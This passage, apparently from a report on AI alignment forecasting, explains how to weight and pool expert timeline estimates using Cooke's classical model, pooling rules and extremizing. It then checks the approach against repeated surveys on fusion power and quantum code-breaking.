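| Below the 5% point | 5% | 30% | 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 45% | 30% | −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 45% | 20% | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% point | 5% | 20% | 0.277 |
| Total | | | 0.531 |

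The test statistic is 2 × 10 × 0.531 = 10.62, which gives a calibration score of about 0.014. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about once in seventy tries. The expert's ranges were too narrow, since half the answers fell outside them when only one in ten should have. If the seeds had fallen 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four bins, the score would have been 0.83. That is the maximum for ten seeds, because ten can't be divided among the bins in exactly the expected proportions.

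### Informative ranges and weights

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards informative ones. For each seed, the organisers take the interval that covers every expert's answers and the truth, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *rₖ* is the fraction of that interval taken up by an expert's bin *k*, the information score for the question is

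Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ* / *rₖ*)

and the expert's overall score is the average over all seeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. But the score measures concentration, which isn't quite the same as narrowness. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seeds. Calibration tends to affect the weight more than information does. If the expert in the table had an information score of 2, the product would be 0.028. Another expert with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of only 1 would get about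 thirty times the weight.

The formula treats calibration scores as more precise than they are. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts who gave identical ranges on ten seed questions but scored 0.83 and 0.39. They differed only in four medians, all of which the lower-scoring expert got exactly right. That expert scored lower because the model counts an exact hit as falling in the bin below the median, which put too many answers in that bin. Hanea and Nane advise against treating such a difference as meaningful, but the weights would still favour the higher-scoring expert by roughly two to one.

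### Evidence that weighting helps

Experts' performance on these tests varies greatly. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts had a calibration score above 0.05.

One analysis tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members, 1,000 times per study. If no expert is really better than another, the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce that result in only two or three studies. So some experts seem to be consistently better, at least across questions in the same study.

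In two comparisons, weighting experts by skill usually produced a better combined forecast than weighting them equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32, but this was an easy test because it used the same seeds that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

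"Won" here means having the higher product of calibration and information. Equal weights were better calibrated in the harder test, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights won because their ranges were narrower. The difference in calibration is small for this score. Still, narrow ranges are the usual fault in expert forecasts, so a funder who mainly fears being surprised by a late date may reasonably prefer equal weights.

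The gain in central estimates was also modest. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole distributions equally and taking the median of the result. Equal weighting of distributions therefore had errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from using whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

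Performance weights help most when the panel contains at least one very well-calibrated expert. They can also fail without any sign of it in the original results. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights beat equal weights on the original seed questions but did worse on held-out ones, no matter how many seed questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

Cooke (2025, *Wisdom or Madness*) concludes that organisers should look for better experts rather than bigger crowds. In 40 panels of at least ten people, the best-calibrated expert's median missed by 6.3 times the true value on average, while the average of the panel's medians missed by about 23,000 times. But Cooke picked the best expert using the same questions on which these errors were measured, and a few quantities with tiny true values probably account for most of the 23,000. Forecast dates can't be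 wrong by a factor of a million, so picking the best member of an alignment panel should help much less.

### Objections to the method

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights do well on new questions and whether they encourage experts to answer each question honestly. Cooke (2008) replied that performance on new questions was the most important issue Clemen had raised.

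Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used a similar method and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights, and illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32% just before the forecast is tested on that tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. The argument is sound. Testing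 on 20% of the seeds reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it, since the held-out seeds are still missing from the record that sets the weights.

Clemen's worry about honesty is also justified, at least in theory, because experts score well by having the right overall pattern of hits and misses. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth on all twenty seeds, split evenly around the medians, the calibration score is about 0.24. If the expert had deliberately given one absurdly high range and one absurdly low one, the true values could have fallen into the four bins as 1, 9, 9 and 1, for a perfect score of 1. In practice, experts rarely know how well they are doing, so this would be hard to exploit.

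The weights can also be very unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and his colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible group of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight in at least one group, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, so the choice of which three questions to drop could shift all the weight from one expert to another.

Most of the favourable reviews come from Cooke and his collaborators. They have published their data, but other researchers' programs have given conflicting results. Colson and Cooke attribute this partly to differences between those programs and the standard software.

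### Five seeds for an alignment panel

The best seeds, according to Hanea and Nane, are predictions about the same subject that come due shortly after the study. Past results on the same subject and predictions about a neighbouring one are acceptable, and past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Seeds should have the same format as the main questions and require judgment, not just memory. A panel on interpretability and scalable oversight might consider these five:

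1. **A recent result.** "How many months passed between the first paper proposing debate as an oversight method and the first published experiment in which human judges answered more accurately with debate than without it?" Like the main question, this asks how long a research success takes. But debate researchers may simply remember the answer, and people could argue about which experiment was first.
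2. **A benchmark score.** "What will be the highest published score on a named oversight benchmark on 30 June 2027?" Nobody can look this up, and the answer arrives within months. However, it depends heavily on how capable the next models are, so it may reward people who follow product releases.
3. **A replication.** "An independent team will rerun a named interpretability experiment on a newer model. What percentage of the original improvement will it find?" This is probably the best of the five, because it tests whether experts can tell a solid result from a fragile one. The drawback is that somebody has to pay for the rerun.
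4. **Announced projects.** "Among the alignment projects that a named funder supported in 2024 and that have since delivered their main result, how many weeks late was the median project?" The answer sits in private records, and the question tests the skill that clinical investigators lacked most, predicting completion dates. But former grant-holders may know part of the answer, and the question leaves out projects that never delivered.
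5. **A paper count.** "How many papers at a named 2027 machine learning conference will have 'interpretability' in the title?" This is easy to score but the worst of the five. It measures how fashionable the subject is, and someone could forecast that very well without knowing whether any of the methods work.

The replication question asks for a percentage because percentile estimates work poorly for small counts. If the organisers asked how many of four reruns would succeed, an expert whose median was one could only answer zero for the 5% point. Taken literally, that answer means a 5% chance of fewer than zero successes, which is impossible.

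None of the five tests the probability an expert gives to an event never happening. The model requires a 95% point, and an event that may never happen might not have one. Cooke also proposed a version for probabilities of distinct outcomes, but Hanea and Nane say that it has rarely been used, needs many more seeds and shouldn't be mixed with the usual version. The organisers could instead ask separately whether each of several announced projects will meet its goal within a year, and score those answers by squared error.

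### How many seeds, and how different

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane would use at least 15 if the panel has up to 35 main questions and at least a day to answer them.

An experiment with language models as the experts suggests that Cooke's weights can work less well with fewer seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used these weights to combine several models' answers to a multiple-choice test. With five seed questions per subject, the combination got 85.85% right, slightly less than the 86.52% from an alternative called global weighting. With fifty, more than human experts are likely to answer, it got 87.42% and beat global weighting.

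Adding more seeds also helps less if they are linked, as forecasts about alignment often are. A single unexpectedly strong model could push the answers to ten benchmark questions into every expert's top bin and make the whole panel look badly calibrated. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) found in simulations that linked seeds could make the usual test reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies on political violence, conflict and economics, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

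A rough correction is to replace the number of seeds in the formula with the equivalent number of independent ones. If the ten seeds in the worked example were equivalent to six, the test statistic would fall from 10.6 to 6.4 and the calibration score would rise from 0.014 to about 0.095, so the expert would pass the usual 0.05 threshold instead of failing it. Calleo also shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones. An alignment panel would therefore gain more from a few seeds about replications and funding records than from another ten about benchmarks.

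### From months to decades

Forecasting skill persists across short-term questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a forecasting tournament on world events, each lasting six to eight months. Intelligence tests taken beforehand helped predict who would do well, but once enough questions had resolved, forecasters' earlier accuracy was a better predictor.

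These results can't show that the same people would be better at forecasting 2045. Some short-range forecasting skills, such as noticing news early and updating quickly, may be of little use over twenty years. A habit of giving suitably wide ranges seems more likely to carry over. But Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities were related.

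Organisers could get some evidence of whether accuracy carries over to longer horizons by using seed questions that resolve at different times, such as after one, three, six and twelve months. If the experts who do best at one month are no better than the others at twelve, their short-range record is a poor reason to trust their forecasts for 2040. If the ranking stays much the same, the case for using it is stronger, though still far from proven.

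### When there is no track record

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sort the ways of identifying good forecasters into five groups, listed here roughly from most to least closely related to skill: past accuracy, comparison with other people's answers, behaviour such as how often someone updates, psychological tests, and expertise. Expertise includes qualifications and publications, which organisers usually rely on to choose a panel. Psychological tests may be less useful for choosing among alignment researchers than among the public, since most of the researchers would presumably score well.

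Scoring experts against other people's answers is useful for distant dates because nobody has to wait for the outcome. The simplest version treats the panel's consensus as the truth. If the consensus is a 40% chance of success by 2036, an expert who says 35% gets a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, and one who says 5% gets 0.35² = 0.1225. This works if the consensus is roughly right. On a panel with sixteen optimists for every pessimist, it would mark the pessimist as unskilled for disagreeing, and weighting experts by these scores would make the panel's bias worse.

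Another approach is to ask experts to predict what their peers will say. The researchers in the AE Studio survey were wrong about when their colleagues expected AGI, so the question would probably separate people who know the field's opinions from people who don't. Someone can know those opinions and still be wrong about the research, but a sceptic who can accurately predict the proponents' answers has probably at least understood their position.

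## Combining estimates that differ by decades

In late November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most theorists expect the answer to be no (P ≠ NP). Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote on 24 November that an answer was still far out of reach. The next day Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote on his blog that he felt in his bones, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

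Fortnow kept his view, repeating in his 3 December post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks nobody understands computation well enough to attempt that. He and Aaronson had followed the same run of AI results, which Aaronson called an endless buffet in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). They also agree on which answer is true and on what would count as a proof, but they disagree about how hard the proof is to find.

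One expert said "not far" and another said "not in my lifetime", but neither gave a date. An organiser who recorded these answers as 2030 and 2060 and averaged them would report 2045, which neither expert predicted. A panel on alignment can easily split the same way.

### What the usual rules do with two curves

Suppose a proponent and a sceptic of interpretability forecast when a team will first pass the hidden-aims test, and both are sure it will happen eventually. The proponent puts the chance of a pass at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2036. The sceptic puts it at 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. The proponent gives a 70% chance of a pass by the end of 2031, and the sceptic gives 5%.

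The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities at each date:

*F(t)* = (1/*n*) Σ *Fᵢ(t)*

For the end of 2031 that gives 37.5%. Quantile averaging works the other way round and averages the experts' dates at each probability level *α*:

*t(α)* = (1/*n*) Σ *tᵢ(α)*

The geometric mean of odds method converts each probability *p* to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. The proponent's odds are 2.33 and the sceptic's are 0.053, so the pooled odds are 0.35, a probability of 26%.

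| | Chance by the end of 2031 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 70% | 2030 |
| Sceptic | 5% | 2060 |
| Linear pool | 37.5% | 2036 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 2036 |
| Quantile averaging | under 10% | 2045 |

A funder who needs the method by 2031 could therefore get three very different answers from the same two people's estimates. The date of 2045 is especially odd because the proponent is 90% sure that a team will have passed by 2036, while the sceptic thinks there is about a 75% chance that nobody will have passed by 2045.

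Quantile averaging also hides how far apart the experts are. Its 80% range here runs from 2032 to 2068. That 36-year width is the average of the proponent's 8-year range and the sceptic's 64-year range, so it would not change if the sceptic moved every date a century later. The linear pool's range, roughly 2029 to 2085, would widen.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when various rules give the right probability. Averaging probabilities is right when one of several cases holds and nobody knows which, for example when either the proponent or the sceptic has the correct picture of the field. The geometric mean of odds is right when both reports repeat the same evidence, among other cases. Quantile averaging makes most sense when the experts' errors cancel, like those of several people estimating the length of one road. It is hard to believe that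 errors cancel this way between two people whose median dates are thirty years apart.

The median is the middle answer. With an odd number of experts, it gives the same curve whether the organisers apply it to the probabilities or to the dates. It resists a single extreme answer, but it can change sharply when a panel is split into two camps. If 11 of 21 panellists say 70% and 10 say 5%, the median is 70%. If one panellist switches from 70% to 5%, the median drops to 5%, while the average falls from 39% to 36%.

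### Confident doubters and the chance of never

The geometric mean of odds responds much more to a confident sceptic than the linear pool. If the sceptic lowers their forecast from 5% to 0.5%, the linear pool falls from 37.5% to about 35%, but the geometric mean falls from 26% to 10%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they give an outcome a low probability. This is an advantage if the sceptic knows of a fatal obstacle, but a weakness if they are careless with small probabilities.

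*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) explains that, under the usual convention, a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0% unless somebody else says 100%. One panellist out of twenty could therefore overrule nineteen who say 70%. Organisers who use this convention should set a minimum forecast, such as 1%, before they see the answers.

The geometric mean can also depend on how the organisers divide up the outcomes. Suppose the proponent gives 70% to success by 2031, 28% to later success and 2% to never, while a more extreme sceptic gives 5%, 5% and 90%. If the organisers pool only "by 2031" and "not by 2031" and rescale the results to add up to 100%, the chance of success by 2031 is 26%. If they pool all three outcomes and rescale in the same way, the same forecasts give 43%. The linear pool gives 37.5% either way.

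Quantile averaging is harder to use when experts think alignment research may never succeed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, point out that it doesn't work where an expert's curve is flat. An expert who gives only a 45% chance of eventual success, for example, has no 50% date to average.

Averaging the probability of eventual success separately from the dates given success can distort the result, so it is safer to work out each expert's complete curve first and then average the curves. Suppose the proponent gives a 90% chance of eventual success and, assuming success, a 90% chance that it comes by 2036, while the sceptic gives 20% and 10%. Their overall chances of success by 2036 are 81% and 2%, which average 41.5%. Averaging the two parts separately gives 55% × 50% = 27.5%, because the sceptic's dates get the same weight as the proponent's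 even though the sceptic thinks success is unlikely at any date.

### Which rule has forecast best

The evidence on how to combine forecasts comes mostly from questions that resolved within weeks or months. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 questions about world politics, using answers from 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the plain average or the median. It was also more accurate on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, with an average squared error of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the plain average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the error more than switching between these rules did, and lowered it to about 0.116 for the geometric mean.

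Other comparisons found smaller differences or a different ranking. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used sets of thirty forecasts from tournaments, the median generally beat the average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts by an AI system for each question. The average scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and a single forecast 0.1182 (lower is better), so combining forecasts improved the score about twenty times as much as switching from the average to the median. But the choice of rule matters most when forecasts are far apart, and ten runs of one AI system probably disagree far less than proponents and sceptics of an alignment agenda do.

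The main methods for combining whole probability curves are the linear pool and quantile averaging. Taylor and Meng describe mixed results from comparing them. Quantile averaging did better on surveys of professional economic forecasters, each method did better in some studies of electricity prices, and the two did about equally well on wave heights. Cooke and his colleagues found the linear pool noticeably more accurate on expert judgments from many fields.

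These results conflict partly because the best rule depends on how well calibrated the individual ranges are. The linear pool comes out too wide if every expert is well calibrated, while quantile averaging preserves the error if the experts' own ranges are too narrow. Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, and the linear pool's extra width would correct for that, so it looks like the better default for alignment.

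*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, however, cites a study in which quantile averaging beat the linear pool when individual forecasts had large biases. Forecasts of alignment may well have large biases too. But the narrower range that quantile averaging produces helps only if the biases cancel, and on a panel made up largely of optimists, they would mostly be in the same direction.

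Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging dates, using past forecasts to set the balance. They tested it on 84 weeks of forecasts of US Covid deaths. Even with new results every week, the people who ran those forecasts changed their combining rule twice in about a year and a half. An alignment panel has no such record, so it has to choose its rule largely on principle.

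### Pushing averages towards the extremes

The average of several forecasts can be too cautious, even when each expert's caution is justified by the evidence they saw. Two experts might start at 50%, see some evidence and both move to 67%, which makes their average 67%. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should also be 67%. If they saw separate pieces of evidence, each piece favours success by two to one, so together they favour it by four to one and the combined forecast should be 80%.

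Forecasters call the correction extremizing, and they usually do it by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the forecast away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that averages of differing forecasts generally need extremizing because averaging doesn't combine the information held by different forecasters. The technique improved scores in several forecasting tournaments. On the Metaculus questions, however, a factor of 2.5 barely changed the squared error and slightly worsened a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

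How far to extremize an average forecast, or move it closer to 0% or 100%, depends on how much information the experts share. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), organisers can use the plain average when forecasters work closely together, but should extremize it more when they use different sources. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) states that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing.

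An alignment panel is more like a team that shares information than a crowd of strangers. Its members read the same papers, and after a Delphi exercise they have also read each other's reasons. If ten interpretability researchers all say 70% because of the same three results, multiplying the log odds of their forecast by 2.5 would raise it to 89% without any new evidence.

Doubling the average log-odds also depends on an assumption about the experts' starting probabilities. For two experts, doubling is the same as multiplying their odds, which Tammet and colleagues show is correct if the evidence is independent and both experts started at 50%. In the example of 70% and 5%, it gives 11%. But 50% is a strange starting point for a hard research problem. If both experts had started at 10%, the sceptic's evidence would have lowered the forecast only slightly and the proponent's would have raised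 it a great deal, so the correct combination would be 53%. Since nobody knows the right starting point for an alignment agenda, organisers should use the average without doubling it.

### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

A pooled curve can be wide because each expert is unsure or because confident experts contradict each other. The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their mean forecasts

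If the proponent's mean date is 2031 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the sceptic's is 2065 with a standard deviation of 25 years, the average of their variances is (9 + 625)/2 = 317. Each mean is 17 years from the midpoint, so the disagreement between them adds 17² = 289, or 48% of the total variance.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 51% of the variance in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, across all the questions that let people express uncertainty in the first three waves. A reader who saw only a typical expert's range would therefore underestimate the standard deviation of the combined forecast by about 30%. The share due to disagreement varied by question, from 47% for trips in driverless taxis to 59% for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2027. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63% of the variance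 overall.

These figures are approximate because the researchers fitted a curve to each person's median and quartiles and had to guess at the tails, which contribute much of the variance. The questions also asked for quantities in a given year, and experts could well disagree more about when an alignment agenda will succeed.

Reporting only the median leaves out how much experts disagree, as the panel's forecasts about mathematics show. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. One outcome doesn't discredit the doubters, but a reader who saw only the 60% would not have known that many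 experts considered the event very likely.

### What the experts are disagreeing about

Before combining forecasts, organisers should find out why they differ. If a proponent knows about an unpublished result and a sceptic doesn't, the organisers can show it to the sceptic. If the two mean different things by success, the organisers need to define success more clearly and ask again.

Disagreement about the fundamental difficulty of alignment is much harder to resolve. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic described a range of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing methods already provide most of what alignment requires. In the intermediate ones, alignment is achievable but takes a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can reliably control AI that is much more capable than people, and researchers can help most by collecting evidence of this and warning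 others.

Organisers can ask each expert how likely these scenarios are and when the agenda would succeed in each one. A proponent and a sceptic might turn out to agree on everything except the scenario:

| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic | Overall chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success by 2031, according to both | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Probability of the scenario, proponent | 85% | 10% | 5% | 70% |
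| Probability of the scenario, sceptic | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The entire gap between 70% and 5% then comes from disagreement about one underlying question. More papers about the agenda may not close that gap, just as Fortnow and Aaronson remained on opposite sides despite having the same proof. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, neither camp changed its views much after two months of argument.

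The two camps Field describes, one seeing AI as a tool and the other as an agent, are divided along similar lines. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 for the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, and safety researchers averaged 1.3. Safety researchers were also more inclined to believe that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.6 compared with 2.4 for academics.

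The camps are loose groupings. Field linked any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. The sample also had only about ten safety researchers. The "tool" view doesn't exactly match Anthropic's optimistic scenarios either, since someone who holds it may think that alignment is unnecessary rather than easy. Organisers should therefore ask each expert directly how difficult they think alignment is, rather than guess from the expert's job or camp.

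### When to publish one number and when to publish several curves

A single pooled probability is enough to decide many ordinary grants. Suppose a foundation can fund an agenda for $10 million and values a working method by 2031 at $40 million. The grant is worthwhile if the chance of success with it is above 25%, whether the experts agree or split into two camps. The linear pool (37.5%) and the geometric mean (26%) are above that threshold, but quantile averaging (under 10%) is below it. Tammet and colleagues similarly note that rules can lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50% but give quite different probabilities. The organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the forecasts, so that nobody can pick the one that supports a favourite project.

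Organisers also have practical reasons to publish a single combined forecast. If they don't, busy readers will make their own summary, and may choose the expert they already agree with. A combined forecast also leaves a record that later researchers can score.

Pooling the forecasts for each agenda into a single number can badly mislead a government that is counting on at least one of several agendas to succeed. Suppose there are ten agendas, each with a pooled chance of 37.5% by 2031. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99%. But suppose it is equally likely that the proponents are right and each agenda has a 70% chance, or that the sceptics are right and each has a 5% chance. The pooled chance for each agenda is still 37.5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 70%. The agendas will tend to fail together if alignment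 is very hard, and the ten pooled estimates don't capture that correlation.

People setting safety margins need the separate curves too. A regulator deciding whether a developer may rely on interpretability in 2031 should know that informed sceptics give it a 5% chance of being ready, even if the average looks tolerable. Separate curves also help a funder choose experiments. In the scenario example, finding out which scenario holds would be far more useful than another small improvement to the method, but a funder who saw only the 37.5% couldn't know that.

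Publishing both the combined and the individual estimates takes little extra work. The organisers can put the linear pool in the summary, beside every expert's anonymous curve and a separate average for each view of how hard alignment is. If a group has only a few members, the organisers should print its size next to its average, because two sceptics, for example, can't represent all the sceptics in the field.

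## Checking against repeated surveys on fusion power and quantum computers

It may take ten or twenty years to find out whether a forecast about an alignment agenda was right. Researchers in other fields have been predicting when problems will be solved for much longer, and anyone can check whether their successive predictions are consistent, even before the problems are solved. Fusion scientists have estimated for decades how far away fusion power is. Since 2019, two researchers have repeatedly asked quantum computing experts when a quantum computer will break a widely used form of encryption. Neither technology has arrived yet.

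### A fixed date and a constant yearly chance

If an expert expects success in 2040 and learns nothing new, the expected wait shrinks by one year every year, from 14 years in 2026 to 10 years in 2030.

Another expert may think that success depends on a lucky breakthrough, which has the same 1-in-30 chance every year. The average wait is then thirty years, and it is still thirty years after a decade of failure. So someone who always says "thirty years away" may be consistent. At those odds, there is a 36% probability of no breakthrough in the first thirty years.

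The same comparison works for probabilities. Suppose an expert's first answers are described by *F(t)*, the chance of success within *t* years. If *s* years then pass without success or any other news, the expert's new answer should be

*F*new*(t)* = [*F(t + s)* − *F(s)*] / [1 − *F(s)*]

An expert might give a milestone a 2% chance of being reached within two years, 20% within ten and 27% within twelve. If it still hasn't been reached two years later, the same forecast implies about a 26% chance within the next ten years. The ten-year figure has risen by six points although the expert hasn't become more optimistic. If the yearly chance were constant, the figure would have stayed at 20%.

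### Fusion: a shorter wait for a later date

Fusion plants would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said how long it would take. They separated the first fusion electricity on the grid from the first commercial plant, and fitted a curve to each set of answers. Adding the fitted waits for first electricity to the year gives the dates that people expected:

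| Year | Fitted wait | Expected date | Slip over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 19 years |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 9.5 years |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 years |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being thirty years away is technically wrong, and that progress is accelerating. The expected wait did fall by 10.5 years between 2002 and 2022, but it would have fallen by 20 years if the expected date had stayed the same. The date therefore slipped by 9.5 years, all of it before 2012. The joke would still be fairly accurate with "twenty" in place of "thirty", since the expected wait fell by only 1.5 years over the full thirty years.

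The last row is better news, because a date that stays put for ten years is what a funder would hope to see. It is weak evidence, though. The curve for first electricity is a parabola, and extending it gives a wait of zero in the early 1980s and again in the early 2030s, so it describes changes of mood and can't be a model of progress. Only one of the publications behind it appeared before 2000, which makes the 1992 figure close to a guess. Straight lines fitted to the same data slope gently downwards, by about 0.25 years per year for first electricity and 0.43 for commercial plants, but neither slope is statistically significant. (The paper's text swaps the two slopes. These are the values in its table of results.)

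Many of the 45 publications also contain no real forecast. About a dozen only quote the joke in some form, and Takeda and colleagues counted them on the assumption that authors who repeat a number probably share the sentiment. One entry of "50 years" comes from a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. Another entry, recorded as 15 years to first electricity, is based on the scheduled date of a sustained fusion reaction, which would not by itself supply power to the grid.

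The mix of people giving dates changed too. Nearly half of the entries for first electricity are from 2020 to 2022, when private companies were prominent. In a 2022 industry survey that Takeda and colleagues cite, three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Public programmes mostly had later target dates. Britain planned to finish its plant by 2040, and Europe expected its demonstration plant to start in the 2050s, after a 2012 roadmap had aimed for fusion electricity by 2050. A shorter average wait could therefore mean that fusion is closer, or that more of the people quoted now work for private companies.

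Investors could put large sums into these companies even if they thought the companies would probably miss their target dates. An investor who would get back twenty times the stake if a company succeeded would break even, on average, at a 5% chance of success.

### The quantum survey and its seven answers

Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, including finding the factors of very large numbers. RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, is secure only while nobody can factor numbers 2,048 bits long. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ survey experts on this for the Global Risk Institute. Since 2019, their main question has been how likely it is that someone will build, within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours.

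This criterion is much better than those in most alignment surveys. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, explain that they avoided asking about "useful" quantum computers because some experts would have pictured a few dozen qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and others millions.

The answers are less precise than the question. Experts choose one of seven bins:

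- under 1%
- under 5%
- under 30%
- about 50%
- over 70%
- over 95%
- over 99%

Mosca and Piani then average the answers twice, once using the bottom of each bin and once using the top. An expert who chooses "about 50%" counts as 30% in the low average and 70% in the high one. In 2024 the low and high averages for the ten-year chance were 19% and 34%. That range reflects the width of the bins and is much narrower than the disagreement among the experts. Four of the 32 put the ten-year chance below 1%, and two put it above 95%.

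People can summarise the same answers very differently. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, give that edition's high reading for the next five years as 11%. But *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) cites the same edition as showing that experts still considered the event extremely unlikely, with a chance below 1%. Both descriptions have a basis, because 24 of the 37 experts chose "under 1%" and the answers of seven others accounted for nearly all of the 11%.

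Applying the low and high values to the published counts for 2024 gives a rough curve:

| Within | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 14% |
| 10 years | 19% | 34% |
| 15 years | 39% | 62% |
| 20 years | 60% | 82% |
| 30 years | 77% | 92% |

These experts don't think the chance of success is the same every year. If they did, a 34% chance within ten years would imply 19% within five and 56% within twenty, but the high readings were 14% and 82%. They expect several years of preparation and then a period when success becomes much more likely.

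The survey has no separate answer for "never", so any probability left after thirty years covers both "later" and "never". The distinction matters for respondents like the expert who gave no horizon more than 50%, reasoning that within 20 to 25 years researchers would either have built the machine or have found out what was stopping them.

### Fifteen years away, for several years

The editions make more sense side by side. The last two columns show what share of the panel gave a chance of about 50% or more:

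| Edition | Experts | Average 10-year chance | About 50% or more within 10 years | About 50% or more within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | 23% | 50% |
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 23% | 55% |
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31% | 27% | 54% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 31% | 66% |
| March 2026 | 26 | 28–49% | 50% | 69% |

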